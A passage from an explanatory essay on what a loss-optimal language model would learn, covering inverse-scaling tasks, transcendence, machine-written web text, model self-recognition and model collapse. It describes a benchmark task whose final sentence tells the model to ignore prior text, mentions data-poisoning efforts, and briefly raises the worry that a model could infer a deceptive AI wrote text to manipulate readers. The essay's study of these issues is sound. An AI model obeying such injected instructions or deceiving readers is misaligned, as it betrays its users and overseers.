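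In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences without following any instructions they contain. The last sentence might be an instruction to ignore everything before it and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentences. Performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ training operations, then declined because larger models started to follow the instruction. The organizers call this inverted-U scaling. A loss-optimal predictor would still copy the last sentence, because every earlier sentence in the document is followed by its copy.

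The organizers scored only this task by loss instead of by which answer the model chose, so a model can get a worse score on it by becoming more confident in a mistake it was already making.

### Changes within a single training run

Besides TruthfulQA, Michaelov and Bergen tested the same eight base models on the ten multiple-choice prize tasks throughout training. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse on six of the ten as it trained. Larger models also declined faster on three of these six: Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model has to end an alternating sequence unexpectedly. On Resisting Correction, only the largest model declined, and it had earlier been among the best.

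| Task | Proposed cause | PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters | 12-billion-parameter model during training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | U-shaped | Possible late fall | – |
| Memo Trap | Strong prior | U-shaped | Clear fall | Poor |
| Redefine | Strong prior | Inverse | Possible fall | – |
| Prompt Injection | Strong prior | Inverse | – | – |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped | No clear trend | Good |
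| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | Inverse | Clear fall | Mixed |
| NeQA | Distractor task | U-shaped | No clear trend | – |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | U-shaped | No clear trend | – |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | Inverse | No clear trend | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Spurious few-shot | U-shaped | Clear fall | Good |
| Repetitive Algebra | Spurious few-shot | Improves | Possible fall | Good |

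Michaelov and Bergen found no clear trend in Modus Tollens scores as training continued, though the scores should fall steadily if the task measured a human error that models gradually learn to copy. The contest organizers followed Anthropic's base models through 400 billion tokens and found that accuracy on the task flipped several times at every size. This looks more like the swings Wen and colleagues found between following what is true and what sounds true than like steady progress toward a human error rate.

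Irregular trends also occur on ordinary tasks, not just the unusual ones that contest entrants set out to find. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 included tasks on which performance got worse, changed direction or showed no trend. These patterns can depend on details of the experiment. On one set of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in the earlier study but improved steadily in another study with different network designs and a different number of answer choices.

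### What models with further training can show

Many of the good recent scores come from models with a lot of training beyond text prediction. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens however long they reasoned, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were almost perfect. Memo Trap was again an exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with extended reasoning than without.

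These results, like recent assistants' scores on TruthfulQA, don't show what prediction alone would have achieved, and the effect of later training varies. In the original contest, training on human preferences made inverse scaling worse on Resisting Correction. In experiments on false capitals and similar facts, Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training made the Qwen3 models give the memorized answer 12.7 percentage points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give it 20.9 points more often.

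The results for PaLM and the version of GPT-4 without further training are better evidence about prediction itself. Together with the likely behavior of a loss-optimal predictor on each task, they suggest that most of the prize-winning failures came from limits on the networks' size and training. None of these studies repeated all eleven tasks on a current base model, so it is unclear how many of the trends would still appear today.

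This doesn't refute the faithful-imitator view. The contest could show that an optimal predictor repeats a human error only if most writers make that error, and no winning task clearly met that condition. On Modus Tollens, the checkers disagreed with the task's answers 1.2% of the time, and a predictor that had learned to repeat a mistake exactly that often would have received a perfect score. A better test would compare the probability a base model gives to a wrong answer with how often people write that answer in the same context. If the model is becoming a more faithful imitator, the two should get closer as its loss falls.

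## Whether an imitator's output can beat the people it imitates

A predictor that gives every human mistake exactly the human probability can still outperform everyone who wrote its corpus, because a user doesn't have to sample from those probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence: a model trained on the output of several experts scores higher than the best of them. Let $R(f)$ be the average mark that answers drawn from $f$ would get on some test. A predictor $\hat f$ trained on experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ transcends them if

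$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The theory assumes unlimited training text and a predictor that can learn any function, so $\hat f$ is the loss-optimal predictor. If each expert is equally likely to have answered any question, transcendence is impossible at temperature 1, by the averaging argument. Transcendence then requires altering the learned distribution, most simply by lowering the temperature.

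### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose every player in a collection of chess games finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes one of five mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies and samples from them also finds the best move half the time, but if it picks the most likely move instead, it finds the best move every time. If the players instead make the same mistake 60% of the time and find the best move 40% of the time, picking the most likely move produces the mistake every time.

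| Temperature | Right, with five mistakes at 10% each | Right, with one mistake at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

An imitator that always chooses the most likely answer will be correct whenever the right answer has more probability than any single wrong one, even if it has less than half. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, each expert always answers correctly in one field and guesses at random in all the others. With ten experts in ten different fields and four possible answers, the imitator gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% in every field and each wrong one 22.5%. On a test that covered the ten fields equally, each expert would average 32.5% and the imitator would score 100%.

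By their theorem on temperature, transcendence occurs at every temperature below some positive value if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best expert on the test as a whole. The proof is that the predictor's average mark approaches the mark for always doing so as the temperature approaches zero. If that mark is above the best expert's, the predictor must already be ahead at low enough temperatures above zero.

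Because the comparison is between averages, a predictor can beat its experts and still be reliably wrong on some questions. If a test mixed the two kinds of chess position in the table, choosing the most likely move would beat the players as long as fewer than about 56% of the positions were of the second kind. Questions about popular myths, like the one in the 70/30 example, are also of the second kind.

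### A chess model that outplayed its training data

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained separate networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but no ratings. Each network then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

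At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That put the first network about 500 points above its cap, and a player with that lead should score about 95% against the weaker player. Both networks beat their caps only at low temperatures. The network with a cap of 1500 didn't beat its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the first network played at temperature 0.001 and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. This fits the researchers' explanation that a weak player often plays reasonably until blundering at a critical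 moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move avoids most blunders.

They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the games capped at a rating of 1000, less in those capped at 1300, and least in those capped at 1500. A crowd of 1000-rated players may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. Players rated 1500 may share more of their remaining mistakes, in which case no vote among them would produce the play of a 2000-rated player.

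That explanation is plausible, but three networks are weak evidence for it, and the networks themselves could also have caused the limit. Karvonen's larger chess network was the same size as these, and its win rate of about 70% corresponds to a rating in the mid-1400s, although its training games included players rated above 2050. A network of this size may have trouble getting far past 1500 whoever it learns from, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured ratings differently.

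Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors, the effect they found, is no evidence that a model could produce a new solution that a human expert couldn't.

### Three routes past the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways a model can surpass the experts it imitates, besides averaging out their errors. The model can choose the right expert for each question, or combine knowledge that no single expert has all of.

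They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. They trained language models on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs. The names were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining.

In the test of averaging, the experts made independent errors. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model that always chose the most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The number of experts matters because too few people in a small group usually agree. If three such experts never gave the same wrong answer, picking their most common answer and breaking ties at random would give the right answer only about 23% of the time.

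The second route requires people to write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ be the mark that $a$ would expect on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of the answers to it that $a$ wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that a predictor sampled at temperature 1 can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

On average, then, the better expert on a question must also have written more of the answers to it. The predictor's lead over $b$ on a question is $g_a(r_a-r_b)$, and its lead over $a$ is $g_b(r_b-r_a)$. To beat both, it needs both leads to be positive on average, and adding them gives the condition. In the earlier quiz without Carla, if Anna the doctor and Ben the lawyer each wrote 80% of the answers in their own field, the left side is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the predictor scores 82% while they each score 70%. The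 condition isn't sufficient. If Anna were better at both subjects and wrote most of the answers, the left side would still be positive, but Ben's answers would lower the predictor's score below hers.

In the matching experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to their own areas. Even at the loosest setting, experts were a fifth as likely to write a fact from an area they knew nothing about as one from an area they had mastered. With enough experts, the models became almost perfectly accurate, and their accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

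Combining knowledge was much harder. In the invented world, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. If one expert knows only the first fact and another knows only the second, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the questions that needed two experts. Always naming the suitable entity that most often followed the second relation would have scored about 20%. More varied wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write down the intermediate step raised the score above 60%.

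Next-token loss doesn't determine the right answer to these questions, because none of them occurred in the training text. Abreu and colleagues argue that a network will find the answer if it is biased toward simple solutions, since storing 80,000 combined facts takes more room than storing 54,500 single facts and a rule for joining them. On this account, memorizing takes more room than learning the rule because the worked combinations are varied. If the model writes out the intermediate step, there is an expert who knows each step, and the model only has to choose the right expert twice.

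### Asking for someone wiser than any author

Sutskever gives a different argument that prediction can surpass people, which is that we can ask the network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. When Patel asked where the network would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people, but added that this would not work indefinitely.

Part of this follows from inference over authors, because a prompt can change how much weight the predictor gives each author. In the earlier example with informed and misinformed writers, each right answer raises the chance that the next is right, but never above 95%, which is how often the informed writers are right.

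If the weights favor a doctor on medical questions and a lawyer on legal ones, the output as a whole may be wiser than anything a real person could write. A low temperature can remove the doctor's occasional mistakes. A suitable prompt can bring out ability that the model wasn't showing. For example, *Playing Dumb* (2026) found that a chess model playing as a weaker player still represents the knowledge behind stronger moves. These methods all recombine or clean up what real authors do.

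No choice of weights helps when every author would get the question wrong. A loss-optimal predictor would continue a text about a superhumanly wise person the way the ordinary author who probably wrote it would.

The predictor may also infer an author that the user didn't have in mind. Hubinger and colleagues compare a prompt for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 with the same prompt in 2022. In 1990 the most likely players would have been exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. They worry that a model prompted with a full solution to making advanced AI safe could infer that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers.

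A trained network might still extrapolate, and some evidence from games suggests that it can. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained a network to predict a player's actions from the situation and the score the player went on to achieve, which let the researchers request a score. On some Atari games, including Seaquest, requesting more than the highest score in the training data worked. Zhang and colleagues count this as another form of transcendence.

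Other work on the method gives reasons not to rely on this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what a network does when the requested score is far above any in the data. It also points out that when luck affects the score, requesting a high one favors actions with a small chance of a huge payoff over actions that do well on average. Text has the same problem. If a story begins with someone becoming a millionaire overnight, a good predictor will expect a lottery ticket, even though buying lottery tickets loses money on average.

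*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a two-step problem in which such an imitator can't combine actions it has seen into a good plan. The data includes every action in every situation, but never the best sequence, which earns a total reward of 2. If a network treats the unfamiliar request for 2 like the familiar request for 1, it won't favor the right first action, because both first actions are equally common in the examples that earned 1.

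Games also have a numerical score, which gives a network a trend to continue. Ordinary text has no such score for wisdom, so it is less clear what continuing the trend would mean.

### Why the superhuman results of 2026 don't settle the question

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a system that starts from human text isn't limited to human ability. But these results don't show that predicting the text was enough, because the systems' training also included reinforcement learning. OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and in the corresponding document for GPT-6 Astra it describes improvements to both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning.

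Pretraining makes an answer more probable when people write it, while reinforcement learning makes it more probable when it earns a reward, for instance by passing a proof checker, even if people have rarely written anything like it. As with the Olympiad medals, reinforcement learning may have created the ability or only brought out one that was already there.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found evidence that at least some of the ability is already in the base model. They sharpened the model's probabilities for whole answers instead of for one token at a time, which can make a large difference. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions begin with method A and all give the same right answer, while 60% begin with method B and are split equally among six wrong ones. At a temperature of 0.25, a model sampling token by token would choose A only 16% of the time, because B is the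 more likely beginning. Raising the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, which is the same amount of sharpening, gives A's solution a 98% chance.

Computing this exactly would mean considering every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program repeatedly regenerates an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the new version if the base model gives it a higher probability. It uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but needs no further training and no information about which answers are right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

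| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Whole answers sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

Low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt the explanation for the rest. They found that programs like Karan and Du's don't come close to the sharpened distribution in a realistic amount of computing time, and that keeping the most likely of several partial answers recovers most of the benefit. When they trained models to match the sharpened distribution much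 more closely, the gains were inconsistent and exceeded those from low temperature only where the base model already suited the task. Their results still support the idea that a base model's most likely answers are better than its typical ones.

Neither study compares the models with the people who wrote their training text, so neither demonstrates transcendence. The problems in both studies also have known solutions. A base model's most likely answer to an exam question may well be right because many people have answered similar questions, but that doesn't help it prove a theorem nobody has proved.

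Averaging and combining could still contribute to a new proof. If someone gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time, they will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 8% of the time. A model whose most likely step is always right would complete them every time. It might also combine a method from one field with a result from another, as in the questions about Glimmerhold. But a new proof also requires finding which steps to take, and that may need a method no author has used. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill discovery" and leave it outside their three routes. Reinforcement learning can reward such a method the first time it works.

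## Machine-generated text and the optimum of a mixed corpus

People may post a language model's text online, and the next model may train on it. This text can include a new proof, though most of it is far more ordinary, and all of it changes the frequencies that a loss-optimal predictor has to match. For a mixed corpus, written partly by people and partly by language models, the optimum depends on how much of the text the models wrote and how it differs from the human-written text.

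### How much text machines write

The most careful estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. It is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to build training corpora. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 32.8% for pages entirely in English, and only about 6% for .edu and .gov sites.

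Detectors make many mistakes on web pages, so the researchers used two and corrected for their errors. They treated every flag on a page archived before 2022 as a false alarm. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of known machine-written text in English and 36% in other languages. The two detectors tend to miss the same pages, which probably makes the estimate slightly too low.

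Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same main detector on 490,000 English pages, without correcting for its errors. The Next Web (2026) reports that roughly 10% of the July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship, but that the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Correcting for missed pages would raise the 10% only to about 14%, so most of the gap between the 10% and the 32.8% must have another cause, perhaps a stricter cutoff for counting a page as AI-written.

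The marketing firm Graphite, which studied only new English articles, found that about half have been mostly AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* gives error rates of about 4.2% for human articles and 0.6% for AI-generated ones in an earlier round of the study.

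Much machine-generated text passes the filters that developers use to clean a corpus. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites using 15 pages from each, all of which had passed a standard quality filter. Of the sites archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written. In tests, the method mislabeled 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of machine ones, though it misses more text from the newest models. The quality filter rejects pages with heavy repetition or too few common English words, and fluent machine text has neither problem.

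Filters can also miss deliberate sabotage. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a project that publishes flawed text to spoil training data. A widely used set of filters removed 131 of them because of their format. It kept the other 27, and 23 of those contained defects.

Developers also add machine text on purpose. TinyStories is a training set of 470 million tokens of children's stories, all written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some developers train on a competitor's output, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the makers of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM of doing this with Claude. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which model had written various texts. The three most accurate attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to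 Claude. The largest developers don't publish their corpora, so nobody outside knows how much machine text they add.

### The lowest loss on a mixed corpus

Let $s$ be the share of documents that machines wrote, and let $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ be the probabilities that the human and machine sources produce document $x$. The loss-optimal predictor gives the document a probability of

$$q(x) = (1-s)\,h(x) + s\,m(x)$$

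A predictor that knew the source of each document would have an average total loss of $(1-s)H(h)+sH(m)$, the weighted average of the two entropies. To find the loss of one that doesn't, write the joint entropy of a document and its source in two ways:

$$H(\text{source}) + H(\text{document}\mid\text{source}) = H(\text{document}) + H(\text{source}\mid\text{document})$$

Rearranging gives

$$H(q) = (1-s)H(h) + sH(m) + \big[H(\text{source}) - H(\text{source}\mid\text{document})\big]$$

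The bracket is the information that a finished document gives about its source. It can't exceed $H(\text{source})$, which is 1 bit when $s$ is one half and 0.8 bits when $s$ is 24%. Not knowing the source therefore adds at most 1 bit of loss per document, the same as the earlier bound for two equally common authors. In a thousand-token document, that is at most 0.001 bits per token.

The predictor keeps the cost this low by working out the source as it reads. After the opening $x$, its next-token probabilities are

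$$q(w\mid x) = P(\text{machine}\mid x)\,m(w\mid x) + P(\text{human}\mid x)\,h(w\mid x)$$

Suppose that each token of machine text gives an average of 0.1 bits of evidence that a machine is writing. With a 24% machine share, the odds start at about 3 to 1 against a machine. After 100 tokens of typical machine text, the odds are about 320 to 1 in favor, and the predictor continues the text almost exactly as the machine would.

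In the 70/30 example, suppose machines give the popular false answer only 10% of the time. Before any clue to the source, the optimal predictor gives that answer a probability of 0.76 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.1, or about 0.56. Once the opening has identified the writer, the probability becomes 0.7 for a human or 0.1 for a machine. A faithful imitator of this corpus therefore makes the mistakes typical of whichever kind of writer the page seems to have.

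Real models can make this inference very accurately. Desai and colleagues tested several on about 36,000 documents, using a single prompt and no other tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Models can sometimes also name the specific author, as Claude Fable 5.2 did for 55% of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Like the earlier results on identifying writers, these come from assistants rather than base models.

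### Whether machine text is easier to predict

Attempts to measure the two entropies directly have been crude. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) estimated 0.716 bits per word for American writing and between 0.574 and 0.618 for essays by 18 language models. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples were too small for the method, and some estimates at the highest temperature were negative, which is impossible for an entropy. The machine essays also covered a narrow list of topics, such as countries and varieties of apple.

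A model's uncertainty better shows how large the difference can be. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median uncertainty of 0.02 nats per token while writing its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) while reading web text.

Predicting the text of a machine-written web page is harder than it was for the model that wrote it, because the predictor usually can't see the prompt. The entropy of machine-written text is at most the entropy of the prompt plus the entropy of the text given the prompt. If a prompt contains 300 bits of information and the model then writes 1,000 tokens at 0.2 bits each, the page contains at most 500 bits, or half a bit per token.

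If human text has an entropy of 2.5 bits per token and machine text half a bit, a corpus in which machines wrote 24% of the tokens has an entropy of about 2 bits. The lowest possible loss is then a fifth lower than on human text alone, although the human text is no easier to predict. A model's loss on a mixed corpus can therefore improve without the model predicting human writing any better. Researchers comparing models trained in different years need to measure each model's loss on the same human text.

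### Whether machine text trains a model to recognize itself

Machine text arguably rewards a network for modelling itself. Suppose a network is predicting a page that another language model wrote. Networks trained on similar text tend to represent it in similar ways, so the other model probably chose each word by a process much like the network's own. If the network recognizes this, it can reuse that process, which may take less computation than modelling an unfamiliar person. This would lower its loss, and it would happen more often if more of the corpus were machine text. Training would then encourage the network to recognize systems like itself, and perhaps to examine its own workings as a shortcut to predicting them.

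A network never sees its own samples in pretraining. The machine text in its corpus came from models that already existed, so the system it learns to model would always be an earlier one. A prompt that merely looked machine-written could also easily lead the network to treat the text as its own kind of writing.

This argument applies to networks with limited resources, since the exact optimum doesn't need shortcuts. It also doesn't imply that the network would need a concept of itself. A network that has learned to add can use the same method to predict anyone's sums, without representing the writer as similar to itself. Much of the machine-generated text online comes from assistants, whose further training has made them write differently from a base model.

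The results of Desai and colleagues fit the claim about earlier versions. Three of the models they tested identified the company behind nearly all texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but usually named an older model than the one that wrote the text. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

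This doesn't establish that a model recognizes its own writing as its own. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten systems had written a text did little better than chance. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries, about the same for its base model's, and near zero for human-written text. The assistant seems to have recognized a kind of writing it could have produced.

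The argument also implies that base models should show recognition, since pretraining is supposed to reward it. G. and Lindsey tested this by giving the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B answers to the same 20 questions, written by the assistant version and four other assistants. The assistant version was much less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers, while the base model was about equally uncertain regardless of who wrote them. In OLMo 3 32B, the effect was also essentially absent from the base model. It first appeared after training on example conversations, and only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers over the other, then extended the effect to text elsewhere.

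Tests of introspection give a similar result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added the internal pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a network's activity, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes in about 40% of trials with an injected concept and 42% of trials without one. OLMo 3.1 32B could distinguish the two cases only after preference training.

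A base model might have the ability but fail to use it when asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported injected concepts only 0.3% of the time by default. When given a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible, it reported them 39.9% of the time, with almost no increase in false alarms.

These results suggest that later training produces most of the self-recognition seen so far. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a corpus full of machine text, because none of these studies varied the share of machine-written text. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, when far less of the web was machine-written. A direct test would train identical networks on corpora with different shares of machine text, then check whether the base models trained on more of it were better at recognizing text by similar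 models or detecting changes to their own activity.

### Model collapse

If a loss-optimal predictor of human text generates documents at temperature 1, without prompts, those documents have the same distribution as human writing. Adding them to the corpus therefore changes no frequencies, and the loss-optimal predictor for the mixed corpus is the same as before, however many times the process repeats.

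Real models can deteriorate when they train on each other's output, which researchers call model collapse. This can happen because each model falls short of the optimum for its corpus and the errors accumulate. It can also happen because something changes the text before it reaches the next corpus, which moves the optimum.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) shows how errors accumulate even if each model copies its training frequencies perfectly. If a word makes up one in a million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that copied that sample's frequencies would never use the word, nor would any later model trained only on its output. Rare words and facts disappear first. If this repeats indefinitely with samples of fixed size, only one outcome remains. Limits on the network's size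 and flaws in its training add further errors.

They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. Performance on real articles got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. The models wrote by searching for likely continuations, which also moves the optimum, because even an exact predictor using that method would have written a narrower set of texts than people do.

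Replacing all the old text is an unrealistic assumption, since web pages stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it, using TinyStories and networks with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Loss rose in every series of models when new text replaced the old, and rose faster when the models wrote at a low temperature. When the new text was added to the old, loss stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves machine-written, so "real" data here means only the data at the start.)

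They worked out why this happens for a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error. When the data accumulates, the new samples in round $i$ are only a fraction $1/i$ of the total, and the error they add shrinks as $1/i^2$. These terms never add up to more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

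| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New text replaces the old | 10 | 100 |
| All text is new, but each round has more of it | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| New text is added to the old | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

If people keep writing too, the error can fall all the way to zero. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove this for a corpus that gains human and machine text in fixed proportions each round. Let $\alpha$ be the human share of the new text, and suppose the training method's error would shrink as $n^{-p}$ with $n$ human samples. Ignoring a logarithmic factor when $p=\alpha$, the error after $t$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as

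$$t^{-\min(p,\alpha)}$$

When $p$ is 0.5, halving this bound takes four times as many rounds if people write at least half of the new text, and 16 times as many if they write only a quarter. If the human text is a biased sample, the models converge to the biased distribution.

The theorem assumes that each model's samples enter the corpus unchanged. In practice, users choose prompts, companies lower the temperature, and assistants have had further training. Suppose machines answer the question from the 70/30 example at a temperature of 0.5, and nothing in a page reveals its source. If each new corpus is entirely machine-written, the share of false answers rises from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%, even though each model is optimal for its corpus. If people write 76% of each new corpus, the share levels off at about 75%.

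The drift can also be toward the truth. If further training teaches assistants to give the false answer only 10% of the time, adding pages they write to the corpus makes its optimum more accurate.

A predictor that can identify a text's source is partly protected from this drift. Mixing in machine text raises the optimal predictor's total loss on a human document by at most $\log_2\frac{1}{1-s}$ bits, by the earlier bound on the extra loss from an unknown author. With a 24% machine share, that limit is 0.4 bits for the whole document. The predictor can continue human pages almost as if the machine pages weren't there, though the machine pages may keep drifting.

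*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. At that share, the exact optimum for a text corpus would lose at most 0.0014 bits per human document. If so little machine text stopped a language model from improving on human text, it would have to be because the model failed to reach the optimum, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of text.

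### Machine work beyond what people had written

A corpus can also contain machine work that no person has matched. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

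By the averaging argument, a loss-optimal predictor's samples at temperature 1 can't score higher on any one question than the author who does best on it. That author need not be a person. Once the corpus distribution includes machine-generated proofs, the limit is the ability of the best process that produced the text, and the predictor should continue such a proof as well as the machine would, making sign errors just as often.

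Having to identify this author would add little to the exact optimum's loss, at most 24 bits per manuscript if the 722 manuscripts were among 10 billion documents. But training would do little to teach a real network how the machine finds proofs, because at 20,000 tokens each, the manuscripts would make up only about 2.4 of every million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. A network could also memorize the published results without becoming able to find new ones.

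Selection can raise the limit above the ability of the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, and its developers publish only solutions that pass a proof checker. The text-generating process is then the model and the checker together, and every published solution is correct. An exact predictor of those pages would complete each one correctly, although the model that wrote them usually failed. The loss wouldn't determine what the predictor did with a problem that the process never solves, because no page would contain a solution to it. Selection is one way for prediction to benefit from the evaluation step that Sutton says generative models lack.

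Hidden reasoning makes the published text much harder to predict. A reasoning model may write out many failed attempts before it finds the construction that makes a proof work, but the manuscript may introduce that construction on its first page. If the model would nearly always find the same construction, the exact optimum must assign it a high probability right after the problem statement. To match this, a network would have to do the equivalent of the model's search within a few steps of computation. Human mathematicians also leave out their failed attempts, but a machine can search for much longer.

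If the developers kept the machine's reasoning, they could put it in the corpus before the proof. Each step would then follow from the text before it, as in the path-finding task when the route was written backward. A competitor with only the finished manuscripts would have to train its network on the harder version, without the reasoning. That network might learn to imitate the machine's style long before it could find the proofs.
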